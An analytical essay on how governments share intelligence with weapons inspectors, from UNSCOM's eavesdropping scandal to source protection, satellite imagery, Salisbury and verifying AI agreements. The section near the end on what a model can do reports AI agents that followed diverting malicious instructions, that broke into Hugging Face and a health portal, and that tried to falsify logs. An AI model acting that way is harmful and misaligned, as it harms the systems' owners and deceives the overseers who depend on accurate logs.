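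### What UNSCOM borrowed

Scott Ritter, a former intelligence officer in the US Marines, joined UNSCOM in September 1991 to set up a unit for assessing information. He told the Yale-UN Oral History (1998) that UNSCOM's chairman had asked roughly 185 countries what they knew about Iraq's weapons, and that about 35 had replied.

From August 1991 the United States flew a U-2 reconnaissance plane for UNSCOM at its own expense. By Ritter's account, UNSCOM chose the targets and sent the list through the State Department. Photo interpreters in Washington examined the film and sent back prints and written reports. The United States therefore knew which places interested UNSCOM and saw the pictures first. It also forbade inspectors to take the prints into Iraq, though Ritter said he often did because he needed them to find the site.

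UNSCOM later also obtained the film and brought in interpreters from other countries. In 1995, with American approval, it began taking rolls of film to Israel. Ritter explained that American analysts looked mainly at fixed buildings, while the Israelis had more experience finding weapons that an enemy keeps moving. This made technical sense but was politically dangerous, because Iraq had fired missiles at Israel four years earlier. The Independent's *Another kind of inspector called* quotes Ritter's defence that he "never handed anything over" and kept the film under his control.

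Inspection teams assembled in Bahrain, where the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia ran a centre called Gateway. Officials there briefed the teams before they entered Iraq and debriefed them after they left. The four governments analysed what the inspectors had seen and passed the results back to UNSCOM. Ritter thought it silly to treat Gateway as a secret, because the Iraqi embassy stood across a lagoon from it. Blix, whose IAEA inspectors did not use the centre, told the Iraq Inquiry (2010) that debriefing inspectors on an American base was not "a very good idea".

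Governments also lent UNSCOM many of its specialists. This was hard to avoid, because most people who know how to find hidden missiles work for armed forces and intelligence agencies. UNSCOM's first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, said that American team leaders had reported directly to Washington during one of the first inspections in 1991, and that he had stopped it.

### Listening to the people who hid the weapons

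By the mid-1990s UNSCOM wanted to study how Iraq was hiding its weapons. Ritter proposed that Israel supply recording equipment for inspectors to carry, and Ekéus approved the idea in 1996. According to a Washington Post article of 8 January 1999, reproduced in Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, inspectors recorded coded Iraqi communications and sent them to Israel, Britain and the United States for decoding. In some of the messages, officials warned weapons sites that inspectors were coming and told the staff to hide things. The decoding took too long for inspectors to catch anyone in the act, but they learned how the concealment worked.

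The units that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein and used the same coded channels for both jobs, so anyone who listened for messages about the weapons would also hear messages about his security. Ekéus told members of the Security Council in early 1997 that tracking weapons might also produce information about Saddam's whereabouts.

UNSCOM did not control what its inspectors collected. In September 1996 Ekéus complained in a memo to the CIA's director, John Deutch, that UNSCOM had carried out three of these missions since January and had been "denied access to the data". Barton Gellman (1999) quoted the memo in the Washington Post on 6 January. UNSCOM's inspectors risked discovery while other people held the recordings.

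In March 1998 the United States took over the operation and installed automatic equipment. American officials said this would protect inspectors, whose lives might be in danger if Iraq caught them with recorders. Ritter said the United States had pushed Britain and Israel out to get sole control of the results. From then on, the only people at UNSCOM the United States allowed to see the results were Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekéus, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer. The United States said it passed on everything relevant to weapons, but UNSCOM had no independent way to check. At one point UNSCOM officials were so suspicious that the Americans invited them to inspect the raw material. Ritter, whom the United States had excluded on security grounds, resigned that August and accused the United States of cutting off the intelligence UNSCOM needed.

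### What the United States kept for itself

American officials confirmed the joint operation in January 1999. They also confirmed that the United States had kept material that might help to destabilise Saddam's government, though they said it had turned out to be of little value. Lippman and Goshko (1999) reported in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* that the officials called this intelligence a byproduct of the search for weapons.

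The purpose of the recordings is disputed. An adviser to Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, told Gellman that UNSCOM had directly helped the United States build an intelligence system "in violation of its mandate". Annan's spokesman rejected the advisers' account of what Annan believed in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999). According to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999), Butler's answer was "Are we spies? Absolutely not!" The recordings can't settle this, since the same conversation could help an inspector find a missile and an air force find Saddam. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that some of the intercepts helped American and British bombers target Saddam's suspected hideouts in December 1998.

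The allegation of 2 March 1999 was more serious. Gellman (1999) reported that UNSCOM had used American technicians to install a system that sent pictures from its cameras at Iraqi factories to Baghdad, and that some of the technicians were intelligence operatives who had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system. The equipment picked up ordinary army communications, which were useful to American military planners but almost useless to UNSCOM. One inspector said UNSCOM had no interest in how an Iraqi army corps rotated its troops. American officials told Gellman they had kept the operation secret from Ekéus and Butler because they did not want to depend on a multinational body that might stop working. Gellman's sources said the CIA had told Duelfer about the operation. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls.

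Ekéus did not believe the claim, because Iraqi technicians were constantly taking the relay stations apart and should have noticed anything odd. Butler was less sure. He reportedly said in private that, if it was true, he and Ekéus had been "played for suckers".

Gellman relied on unnamed officials and classified documents, and the United States neither confirmed nor denied his report. In January a senior official had said that everyone the United States placed on UNSCOM's teams worked for UNSCOM. In March, spokesmen for four parts of the government declined to repeat such a denial. The report was detailed and included the officials' reasons for what they had done, so it is probably mostly right, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the joint operation.

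Gellman's sources also said that officials had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control. They went ahead because the stakes were high and discovery seemed unlikely. This resembles the calculation a government makes before disclosing a secret, except that much of the loss would fall on other countries that relied on inspections. The officials seem to have underestimated the risk of discovery. Some of UNSCOM's technical staff noticed strange transmissions, as did an Iranian agent in Baghdad, who guessed that Americans were responsible. Britain intercepted the agent's message and in May 1997 asked the Americans for an explanation, apparently without getting one.

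### What it cost UNSCOM

Iraq had long complained that the inspectors were spies, and UNSCOM had replied that Iraq's deceit made intrusive methods necessary. Gellman thought the disclosures suggested that both were right. Iraq could now quote American officials to support a complaint that many governments had treated as an excuse.

But the scandal did not drive the inspectors out of Iraq. They left on 16 December 1998, just before American and British air strikes and three weeks before the first reports. In *Iraq Disarmed*, Ekéus (2023) blames Iraq's obstruction and a divided Security Council, in which Russia, France and China wanted to relax the sanctions on Iraq while the United States and Britain did not. He dates that split to the period from autumn 1995, before the recordings started. The Iraq Inquiry quotes a March 2000 interview in which the speaker, apparently Ekéus, called political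 problems in the Council the "only reason" for UNSCOM's failure. That goes too far, and Ekéus had approved the recordings himself, but the order of events supports his main point.

The disclosures about spying through UNSCOM reduced its chances of returning to Iraq. Arms Control Today wrote in early 1999 that they might have "fatally undermined" its credibility. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that they discredited the whole organisation and were one reason the Security Council decided to replace it. Iraq then kept the replacement out for almost three years, which hurt the CIA as well as the UN.

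UNSCOM's achievements with governments' help weigh against the concern about spying. In early 1999 a panel of experts chaired by the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim reviewed its record for the Security Council. Amorim (1999) reported in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels Established* that UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had imported. It had supervised or certified the elimination of more than 88,000 chemical munitions and over 600 tonnes of chemical agents. It had also uncovered Iraq's biological programme and its work on the nerve agent VX. The panel concluded that most of Iraq's banned programmes were gone.

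Intelligence deserves only some of the credit for this. Iraq declared many of the weapons itself, and Blix attributed the breakthrough on biological weapons to the defection of Saddam's son-in-law in 1995. But a former IAEA inspector writes in SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors proved to* that several governments supplied "excellent intelligence" on where to look. Israeli intelligence contributed significantly to UNSCOM's successes, according to *Saddam's Secrets*, a Publishers Weekly review of Tim Trevan's book about UNSCOM.

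The recordings began only in 1996, after most of these discoveries, and the panel noted that the investigations had produced less and less in recent years. UNSCOM seems to have got most of its results from tips, photographs and trade records, while eavesdropping caused most of its trouble. Ekéus could not have known this would happen. Iraq had just admitted hiding an entire weapons programme, so learning how it hid things was a reasonable aim. The equipment in the camera system is much harder to defend, since by all accounts UNSCOM got nothing from it.

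### One way only

Amorim's panel, whose 20 members included Duelfer, recommended that the relationship with suppliers of intelligence "should be one-way only", but allowed for dialogue with them to clarify and refine assessments. It also wanted the UN to employ as many inspectors as possible directly and to take fewer people on free loan from governments. In December 1999 the Security Council created UNMOVIC along the lines the panel had recommended.

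Blix described his own approach in *Anticipating Inspections*, a June 2000 interview in Arms Control Today. He had the impression that intelligence had reached UNSCOM by many routes and that different groups had handled it. At UNMOVIC, one expert would receive all of it, and Blix reserved the right to see it too. The supplier would decide whether anyone else could see it and whether inspectors could act on it. UNMOVIC would give suppliers nothing in return, and Blix would dismiss anyone he found working for another agency. He also stopped using Gateway and sent inspectors through Cyprus instead. UNMOVIC bought some of its satellite images commercially.

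He kept to the rule only in part. Even in 2000 he said that UNMOVIC might have to tell intelligence suppliers what it was interested in. Ten years later he told the Iraq Inquiry "I think we probably told" suppliers whether their tips had led to anything. He said a stricter chairman would have made them wait for his reports to the Security Council, but he thought the flexibility had been reasonable. UNMOVIC also resumed using American U-2s in February 2003, so the United States could again see which places interested the inspectors.

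A rule about what information UNMOVIC shared could not stop a government from taking information without permission. Blix later said that shortly before the war an American official had shown him photographs that could only have come from inside UNMOVIC, and had refused to explain how he got them.

### Should anything flow back?

The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, thought Blix's rule was a mistake. It argued that if inspectors tell a government what they found, the government can correct its assessment and send better information. According to the institute, this exchange had been critical to many of the most successful inspections of the 1990s. Governments can also check that inspectors are using their information properly, which makes them more willing to share more. If inspectors find smuggled equipment, the country it came from can prosecute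 the exporter. The institute distinguished this from spying because inspectors would share only relevant information, under a controlled procedure.

The objection is that the exchange can lead states to deny an inspection body access. Most inspected states have more power to refuse than Iraq had in the 1990s, and a state that expects its enemies to hear what inspectors saw has a reason to keep them out, as Iran has argued since the attacks on its nuclear sites. Limiting the answers to relevant information does not remove this danger. Inspectors are supposed to establish where working missile factories are, but those factories are also military targets. Blix said that the air strikes of December 1998 had apparently hit a number of them.

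The institute's case is strongest for short answers about particular tips. To judge an informant, a government needs to know only whether the inspectors found what he had described. One official could give that answer and keep a record of it, without anyone debriefing the team about the rest of the base. Saying that a tip was wrong is also fairly safe for the inspected state and may help to clear it. But an inspection body couldn't report only the wrong tips, because governments that supply tips would soon take its silence to mean that the tip was right.

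An inspection body could instead report its findings to every government at once. UNMOVIC reported to the Security Council, so the United States could learn from Blix's public briefings that most tips had turned up nothing, and a strict one-way rule would have deprived it of fairly little information. The IAEA has less freedom to do this, as Blix pointed out in 2000, because its safeguards agreements require it to keep what states tell it confidential. A government that sends it a tip may wait years for a public report that shows whether the tip was right.

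## How can evidence be shared without exposing its source?

A government's tip may endanger its source before the government learns whether the tip was right. The government can reduce the danger by changing the form of what it shares. For example, it might show a document without handing over a copy, blur a photograph, or give inspectors an address and let them collect their own evidence. These precautions usually make the evidence less persuasive, some much more than others.

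### Why harmless facts can identify a source

Removing an informant's name from a report is often not enough, because the accused state can work out who knew the information in it. Suppose a weapons programme has 300 staff, of whom 40 know that the alloy in one part has changed and 30 know that a test failed in March. If another government gives an inspection body only one of these facts, the state's security service is left with dozens of suspects. If it gives both, even months apart, the service can narrow its list to the people who knew both, and there may be only four of them.

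If knowing about the alloy had nothing to do with knowing about the test, we would expect about 13% of the 30 people who knew about the test, or four people, to know about the alloy too. A third fact known to half the staff would probably narrow the four to two. The security service could then tell each of them a slightly different story and wait to see which version reached a foreign government.

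The facts can come out years apart, through different governments or newspapers. Lawfare, an American website on national security law, describes a similar danger for intelligence officers, whom a hostile service can identify by assembling unclassified details into a "mosaic". Somebody therefore has to keep a record of everything that has come out about a source. The record also helps in choosing what to share next. If all 30 people who knew about the failed test had also known about the alloy, sharing both facts would still have left 30 suspects.

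Agencies can abuse this argument because only they know what the other pieces are. The journalism scholar Charles Davis told Defense Media Network that the theory is ambiguous enough to justify withholding almost anything. One remedy would be to make the agency estimate how many people could still be suspected of being the source after a disclosure, and give that estimate to a reviewer cleared to see the file.

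### Five ways to change what is shared

A government can let inspectors read material in a secure room without taking copies, much as Iran saw the alleged studies only on a screen. This prevents copies from leaking and makes a leaked document harder to trace, but readers can still remember details such as a name. It also depends on people obeying the rules, and Ritter often took American U-2 prints into Iraq when he was not supposed to.

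Inspectors who can read a document but not keep a copy cannot easily run forensic tests or check a page again when a new question comes up. The IAEA identified the Niger letters as forgeries by comparing copies with genuine correspondence. A supplier that refuses to part with a document could still let an independent examiner test the original on its premises, and let inspectors return to reread it as often as they like.

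Reducing the resolution of a satellite photograph hides how good the original camera was. If each pixel covers 10 centimetres of ground, averaging every block of 25 pixels produces a picture at 50 centimetres, no sharper than pictures that companies sell. But a lorry eight metres long shrinks from 80 pixels to 16, so inspectors may be able to tell that it is a lorry but not what kind. Averaging also leaves the shadows and the viewing angle, which can reveal when the picture was taken and sometimes which satellite took it.

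**Separable reports.** American agencies often write a report so that they can share one part without the rest. They call this part a tearline, after the line where an official could tear the page. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, set the rules in a 2012 directive, *Tearline Production and Dissemination*. A tearline must agree with the original report but may omit anything that would identify the source or that another government supplied under restrictions. An agency normally has seven days to answer a request for a tearline, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent, and must justify a refusal.

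Like any sanitised disclosure, a tearline may fail to convince its readers, and the directive partly addresses this. When an agency passes on an unevaluated report of a threat inside the United States, it must describe the source's credibility as "potentially credible" or "undetermined" and add as much context as it safely can. Agencies that change their opinion of a source must also tell recipients. Inspectors would benefit if agencies owed them the same duty, since one of Powell's sources on mobile factories was a known fabricator. But the directive was written mainly for American readers, and a separate policy covers releases to foreigners.

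**Delaying disclosure** helps if the danger to the source fades before the evidence loses its value. An informant may emigrate, or a country may stop using a cipher that others have broken. A picture of ships in harbour helps an enemy for a day or two, while a picture of a half-built reactor can help inspectors for years. But a state can destroy the evidence in the meantime, as Syria did. Delay also does little to protect an informant who expects to stay in the same job until retirement.

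**Sharing only a location** requires inspectors to take very little on trust. In *Future Directions in IAEA Safeguards*, Carlson (2018), who once ran Australia's safeguards office, points out that inspectors can readily test a tip about a particular place. If the tip is wrong, the accused state has an interest in letting them show that. An address also reveals little about where it came from, and inspectors can give the source some further protection by asking to see ten workshops in the same district, although nine of the visits may be wasted.

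Giving inspectors a location persuades nobody until they find something there, and sometimes no government knows of a location to give. Carlson writes that there were signs in the 1990s that Iran had obtained undeclared nuclear material, but no information about a particular site that would justify an inspection until 2002.

### Pictures that anyone can buy

Inspectors who know where to look may be able to replace a secret photograph with a commercial one. The idea predates the IAEA's use of it. *North Korea is defying safeguards on nuclear weapons* (Doyle, 1994) reported that by March 1994 researchers at King's College London had bought satellite pictures of Yongbyon for £1,500 each. A comparison of images from 1986 and 1990 showed a lot of construction at the reprocessing plant. The IAEA then refused to use commercial pictures to check safeguards, even though its Board had acted on American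 satellite pictures a year earlier.

Poor quality may have been part of the reason. One of the researchers, Bhupendra Jasani, said civil satellites could show objects half a metre across, which seems optimistic for 1994. The newspaper also relied on American sources for its account of the new construction's purpose.

By 2015 the agency's safeguards department had its own satellite imagery facilities. Carlson lists commercial images among the information the agency collects itself, but he doubts that it has the money to do much searching. Its safeguards budget in 2017 was about $185 million, less than 4% of what New York City spent on its police. The agency can therefore study a suspicious building much more easily than it can find one in a large country.

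Commercial satellite images have improved greatly. Vantor, an American company formerly called Maxar, says it can show details about 30 centimetres across and photograph some places up to 15 times a day. Doyle gave 20 centimetres as the limit for military satellites in 1994. 38 North used commercial images to work out that digging at North Korea's buried waste site began between 6 and 17 March 2023. In 1992 the agency had depended on a government for pictures of the same site.

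Commercial images can also correct a state's own account. On 2 July 2020 Iran released a photograph of what it called an "industrial shed" under construction, where there had been an "incident". *Understanding Nuclear Threats* (Zegart, 2023) contrasts this account with satellite images. The building was a centrifuge workshop at Natanz, and an explosion had wrecked much of it. Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, counts easier sharing among the main benefits of open sources. She also warns that mistakes can spread quickly and that publication may prompt countermeasures.

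However, satellite images cannot show what happens inside a building. In October 2024 Israel bombed a building called Taleghan 2 at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taleghan 2* (2024) used commercial images to show that equipment had appeared outside the building in recent years, and that Iran had covered the ruins and put up screens within ten days of the attack. The most important question was what had gone on inside, and on that readers had to trust an unnamed Western government, which told the institute it had evidence of recent work related to nuclear weapons. The institute did not know exactly what the work was, and the explosives it thought most likely also have ordinary military uses.

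### When companies and governments withhold pictures

Inspectors who buy satellite images from companies can still depend on governments for access. *US Satellite Company Planet Labs Announces Blackout On Middle East War Pics* (AFP, 2026) reports that American law lets the government restrict companies that sell sharp satellite images, for reasons of security or foreign policy. During the war with Iran in March 2026, the American company Planet Labs delayed its pictures of the region by 96 hours, then by two weeks. On 4 April it told customers that it would withhold them indefinitely at the government's request. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reports that the company would make exceptions for urgent needs or the public interest. Another company, Vantor, said the government had not contacted it, but it was applying its own limits.

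Iran could have used recent pictures to aim at American bases, but the restrictions also covered things the government might have found embarrassing. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that early pictures had shown American strikes on civilian buildings and more damage to American bases than the government admitted. According to the same report, the restrictions would also make it harder to monitor Iran's nuclear programme. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) announced in July that Planet was restoring its Middle East images, but in November the companies were again reported to be limiting access.

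In November 2026 the European Commission confirmed that it too limits some satellite images to protect European interests, but it did not say where. Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026) reports that Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, had found extra delays of about 24 hours for images of Gaza, Israel and nearby areas. These images are free, and the optical ones show nothing smaller than about ten metres. A day's delay matters little when monitoring construction, but it could matter during a hurried clean-up.

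The IAEA might qualify for one of Planet's exceptions. But an inspection body that buys all its pictures from American companies depends on the United States even when it is checking American intelligence, and an accused state would point this out. It would help to buy from suppliers in several countries, including Chinese companies, whose pictures Washington cannot easily withhold.

### Proving that a picture is real

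Governments and newspapers were faking satellite evidence before AI made it easy. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, Russia published satellite pictures that appeared to show Ukrainian missile launchers near the scene that day. The best check was to compare them with pictures of the same fields from a different supplier. Bellingcat did this with commercial images in 2015 and found that the vegetation and ground markings did not match the dates Russia had given.

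AI can now generate a plausible landscape in seconds. Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Fake Geography?*, trained a system to redraw a neighbourhood of Tacoma, in Washington State, to look like Seattle or Beijing. They could usually identify the results by their odd colour, texture and sharpness. Detection may be harder now, because image generators have improved a great deal and a detector trained on one generator may miss the output of another. Fakes also let a guilty state more plausibly dismiss a genuine picture as a forgery.

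The supplier can prove where a picture came from, as an alternative to having it examined for signs of forgery. When the satellite or ground station produces an image, a computer reduces it to a short number called a hash and signs the hash with a secret key. Anybody with the matching public key can check the signature, and changing a single pixel makes the check fail. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, publishes a standard for attaching such signed records to images.

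Blurring a photograph to protect a source also invalidates the digital signature. For ordinary photographs, *VerITAS* (Datta, Chen and Boneh, 2024) describes a system that can prove mathematically that a published picture came from a signed original through permitted edits, such as cropping or blurring, without revealing the original. It works on 30-megapixel images. In principle, an intelligence agency could use the same method to show that it had made a photograph less sharp and changed nothing else.

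The audience would still have to trust whoever holds the key. A government that controls a spy satellite could use the key to sign a forgery, so the method would be most useful for commercial pictures, because the company selling them is not the one making the accusation. A signature also cannot show whether somebody has put a decoy on the ground or whether the analyst has interpreted the scene correctly, and most of the pictures that Powell showed the Security Council would have passed a signature check.

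### What the Salisbury samples left open

Samples can replace secret evidence more completely than pictures can, as the IAEA found at two sites in Iran, but some questions still require intelligence. On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. A police officer, Nicholas Bailey, also fell ill. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed, and asked the OPCW to check.

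According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), its team checked the patients' identity papers, took their blood, and collected samples from contaminated places. The team kept an unbroken record of who had handled each sample. It also took portions of the British samples so that the OPCW's laboratories could check Britain's analysis. Britain's statement to the other members, *OPCW Executive Council meeting* (Wilson, 2018), adds that the team used only its own equipment and that all four laboratories found the nerve agent.

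The OPCW published a summary confirming Britain's finding and put the chemical's name and structure in a classified report. Britain asked the OPCW to share that report with every member state, including Russia. Nobody had to know anything about British intelligence to judge the result. Access was easy to arrange because Britain, the accuser, was inviting inspectors into its own country.

But as Wilson acknowledged, neither the British laboratory nor the OPCW had identified the country or laboratory that made the poison. The OPCW noted the poison's high purity, which Britain took to suggest a highly sophisticated laboratory. Britain relied on intelligence and other evidence to blame Russia. It said that Russia had made small quantities of Novichoks within the past decade and had studied how to apply nerve agents to door handles. British scientists had found the highest concentrations of the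 poison on Skripal's front door handle. Britain also said that Russian military intelligence had targeted Yulia Skripal's email accounts in 2013.

DW's *UK* (2018) reports that Britain's national security adviser, Mark Sedwill, set out much of this in a public letter to NATO the day after the OPCW announced its result. He gave conclusions without documents or intercepts. Releasing the detail about door handles may still have been risky, because probably few people in Russia knew about that research.

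Britain's allies do not seem to have waited for the laboratory results, since more than 20 countries had expelled Russian diplomats by the end of March, about two weeks before the OPCW reported. The results probably mattered more to governments that did not already trust Britain, and they made it harder to dispute the identity of the poison. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, still claimed that a laboratory had found a different chemical, BZ. The OPCW explained that a related substance had been in a control sample, which its own laboratory had prepared to test the other laboratories.

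That summer two more people fell ill in nearby Amesbury, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. The OPCW (2018) found the same nerve agent, in a sample 97–98% pure. This linked the two poisonings but did not show who was responsible. In September Britain charged two men it described as Russian intelligence officers. It had traced their movements using security camera footage and travel records. Bellingcat later published what it said were their real names, based largely on leaked Russian databases.

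### The warnings about Ukraine

In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the United States and Britain published an unusual amount of intelligence about Russia's plans, but almost none of the raw evidence. On 3 December 2021 the Washington Post described an American document, illustrated with satellite photographs, warning that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In January 2022 Britain said Russia was considering Yevhen Murayev, a Ukrainian politician, to lead a puppet government, an idea he ridiculed.

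Anybody could check part of this, because commercial satellites had photographed the camps and Russians were posting videos of tanks on trains. But those images would have looked much the same whether Russia was planning to invade or bluffing. The warning about Russia's intentions depended on secret sources, and the two governments asked the public to trust them.

On 3 February 2022 an American spokesman, Ned Price, said that Russia might film a staged attack as an excuse for war. Journalists were wary of such claims after Iraq, and Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked for the evidence. Price replied that his statement was the declassified information. Two weeks later the Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, told the Security Council that he had come "not to start a war, but to prevent one." This was a fair distinction, since exaggerating the Russian threat would have embarrassed the United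 States when no attack came, but would not have led it to invade another country.

Allied governments received more detail in private and still disagreed. France's senior military officer, General Thierry Burkhard, said afterwards that French intelligence had thought an invasion would do Russia too much harm. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the war began and had to leave by road. More raw evidence might not have changed these governments' minds, because they accepted that the troops were there but doubted that Putin would use them. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained in January that the public warnings were causing panic and hurting the economy.

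The disclosures did not prevent the war, but they probably helped in other ways. Allies had weeks to prepare sanctions, and agreed on severe ones within days of the invasion. The warnings also made Russia's excuses less believable. On 18 February separatist leaders in eastern Ukraine released videos announcing an emergency evacuation, but the metadata showed that the videos had been recorded two days earlier. The staged attack that Price had described never appeared, though nobody outside Russia knows whether his warning was the reason.

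The invasion then publicly confirmed the main prediction. Claims about hidden weapons are rarely confirmed this way, so it is hard to say how well a similar campaign would work against a secret programme. Wong (2022) reported in the New York Times article *U.S. Officials Repeatedly Urged China to Help Avert War in Ukraine* that American officials had spent three months showing intelligence on the build-up to China, a friend of Russia, and asking it to intervene. China declined and, according to the officials, passed what it had learned to Russia.

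## What would intelligence about AI developers consist of, and who could receive it?

As with the warnings about Ukraine, outsiders could check only part of any intelligence about companies that build advanced AI. The companies' largest data centers are easy to photograph, but a photograph does not show what the computers inside are doing.

No international agreement limits AI development yet, so governments still have to decide what would count as a violation, and the evidence of one would depend on the rule broken. They might require each other to declare every large data centre, cap the computing used to train a model, or forbid the release of models with dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

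| Possible rule | What outsiders may see | What usually takes an intercept or someone inside |
|---|---|---|
| Declare every large data centre | Construction, power lines, cooling equipment, heat, shipments of chips | Disguised sites, and who is renting the chips |
| Cap the size of training runs | How many chips a site could hold and roughly how busy they are | Whether the chips are training a model, and for how long |
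| Release no model with certain capabilities | Models that anyone can download, and damage from incidents | Test results, and models the company keeps to itself |

### Finding the buildings

AI developers train and run their models on specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. The largest data centres draw hundreds of megawatts, as much as a city, so they need substations and rows of cooling equipment that satellites can easily photograph. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, says intelligence agencies probably already know where the large sites are.

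Public sources give a less complete picture. In November 2025, the research group Epoch AI launched a database of the largest AI data centres, based on satellite images, permits and company announcements. It estimated that the data centres in the database held about 15% of the world's AI computing power. But Epoch mainly studied large American sites that nobody was hiding, so its figure is a poor guide to how many secret sites an intelligence agency would find.

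*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), treats satellite images as only a supplement to better methods, because a determined state could put a data centre underground, underwater or inside what looks like another kind of building. Hiding it would carry risks, though. Few companies know how to build a data centre underwater, for example, and somebody at one of them might talk.

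A violator might not need a large site at all. The draft treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of arithmetic in a computer. An H100 can do about 989 trillion of these a second. If 1,000 of them work at half that speed, the time to reach the limit is

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5) ≈ 2 million seconds, or 23 days

Those chips would draw about 1.4 megawatts, roughly as much as a thousand American homes, and could sit in a building that looks like any small factory. A 300-megawatt site has room for more than 200,000 of them, and a tenth of those could finish the same run in about a day. Satellite images might therefore miss the small site, and would show the large one without revealing that a forbidden run had taken place there.

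A looser limit would be easier to monitor. If it were a thousand times higher, 1,000 chips would take 64 years to reach it, so a violator would need a site big enough to attract attention. The draft sets a low limit because of the expectation that better methods will make small training runs more dangerous over time. That expectation may be correct, but a treaty with such a low limit would depend more on intercepts and informants than on pictures.

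Measuring a site's electricity use more closely would help somewhat, because training a model and answering users' questions use the chips differently. Baker and colleagues find such measurements too coarse to fully check compliance with most rules. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also expect them to be unreliable when a government is trying to disguise what its chips are doing.

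### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track AI chips than search for secret data centres. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, while a developer can spread a training run over many buildings. A government looking for diverted chips could use customs records, invoices, intercepted emails and reports from dealers. Much of this evidence is commercial, so a government could often share it without revealing anything about its satellites or spies.

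A violator might need so few chips that tracking could miss them. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. The 1,000 chips in the example above are less than 0.1% of that, and a dealer could lose track of that many through ordinary bad record-keeping. Tracking works much better for a project that needs 100,000 chips.

A developer can also rent chips instead of buying them. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* mentions new American restrictions on Chinese organisations that rent computing power from data centres overseas. Customs records might show that the chips went to a legitimate company in a third country, and satellite images might confirm that the data centre exists, but neither would identify who was renting the chips. To find that out, an intelligence agency would need the contract, the payment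 records or the network traffic.

### Finding out what a model can do

A trained model's capabilities are the hardest thing to judge from outside. An intelligence agency might intercept a company's test results or recruit an employee who had seen them. It might even steal the model, which is a file, and test it, but then it would be very reluctant to show anyone the evidence.

Some companies publish their models for anyone to download, so testing those models requires no secret source. In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published results from its tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. DeepSeek or another government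 could download the same models and repeat the tests.

Incidents can also reveal what an unpublished model can do, because they leave traces on the victims' computers. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes two from 2026. Nearly 700 AI agents built with models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A victim can show its records to investigators without exposing a spy. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to falsify logs, so investigators can't assume such records are complete.

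### Reports from staff

All three verification proposals rely partly on people. Baker and colleagues found that OpenAI credited 287 contributors for GPT-4, Meta credited 529 for Llama 3 and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows of a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. If 287 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or about 94%. If only 20 know, it is about 18%.

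Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are "likely to be effective". Baker and colleagues are less sure, and their caution seems justified. They say a violator can restrict the work to a few people it has vetted and keeps under surveillance. They add that AI may soon do much of the engineering, leaving fewer people to ask, though somebody would still have to build and maintain the data centres.

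Informants know the same kinds of things as whistleblowers but face more danger. A formal whistleblower programme needs the permission of the country under inspection, which would promise not to punish employees for reporting a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees meet inspectors in person at regular intervals. If everyone does, the company can't tell from the schedule who reported something. An informant secretly recruited by a foreign agency has no such protection and may face prison.

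The draft treaty would extend its protection to whistleblowers' families and close associates, and its authors suggest offering asylum and money. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers in total, of whom probably a few hundred are critical. That is few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and for a security service to watch them closely.

### Who would do the spying?

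Baker and colleagues make national intelligence one of six layers of verification, alongside whistleblowers, interviews and three technical methods that rely on the chips themselves or on devices attached to them. They would leave the spying to states, arguing that states have spent decades building their intelligence agencies and that the IAEA has often learned of violations from governments instead of finding them itself. Letting an international body spy would also expose every member to a new risk.

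Many countries could not do much spying. Baker and colleagues suggest that in an agreement between the United States, China and others, a third country might rely on the two rivals to watch each other. This would probably work for violations that one of them wanted to expose. It would work less well if the violator were a friend of the country that discovered the violation, as American silence about Israel and Pakistan showed. The third country would also have trouble judging an accusation that the other side denied.

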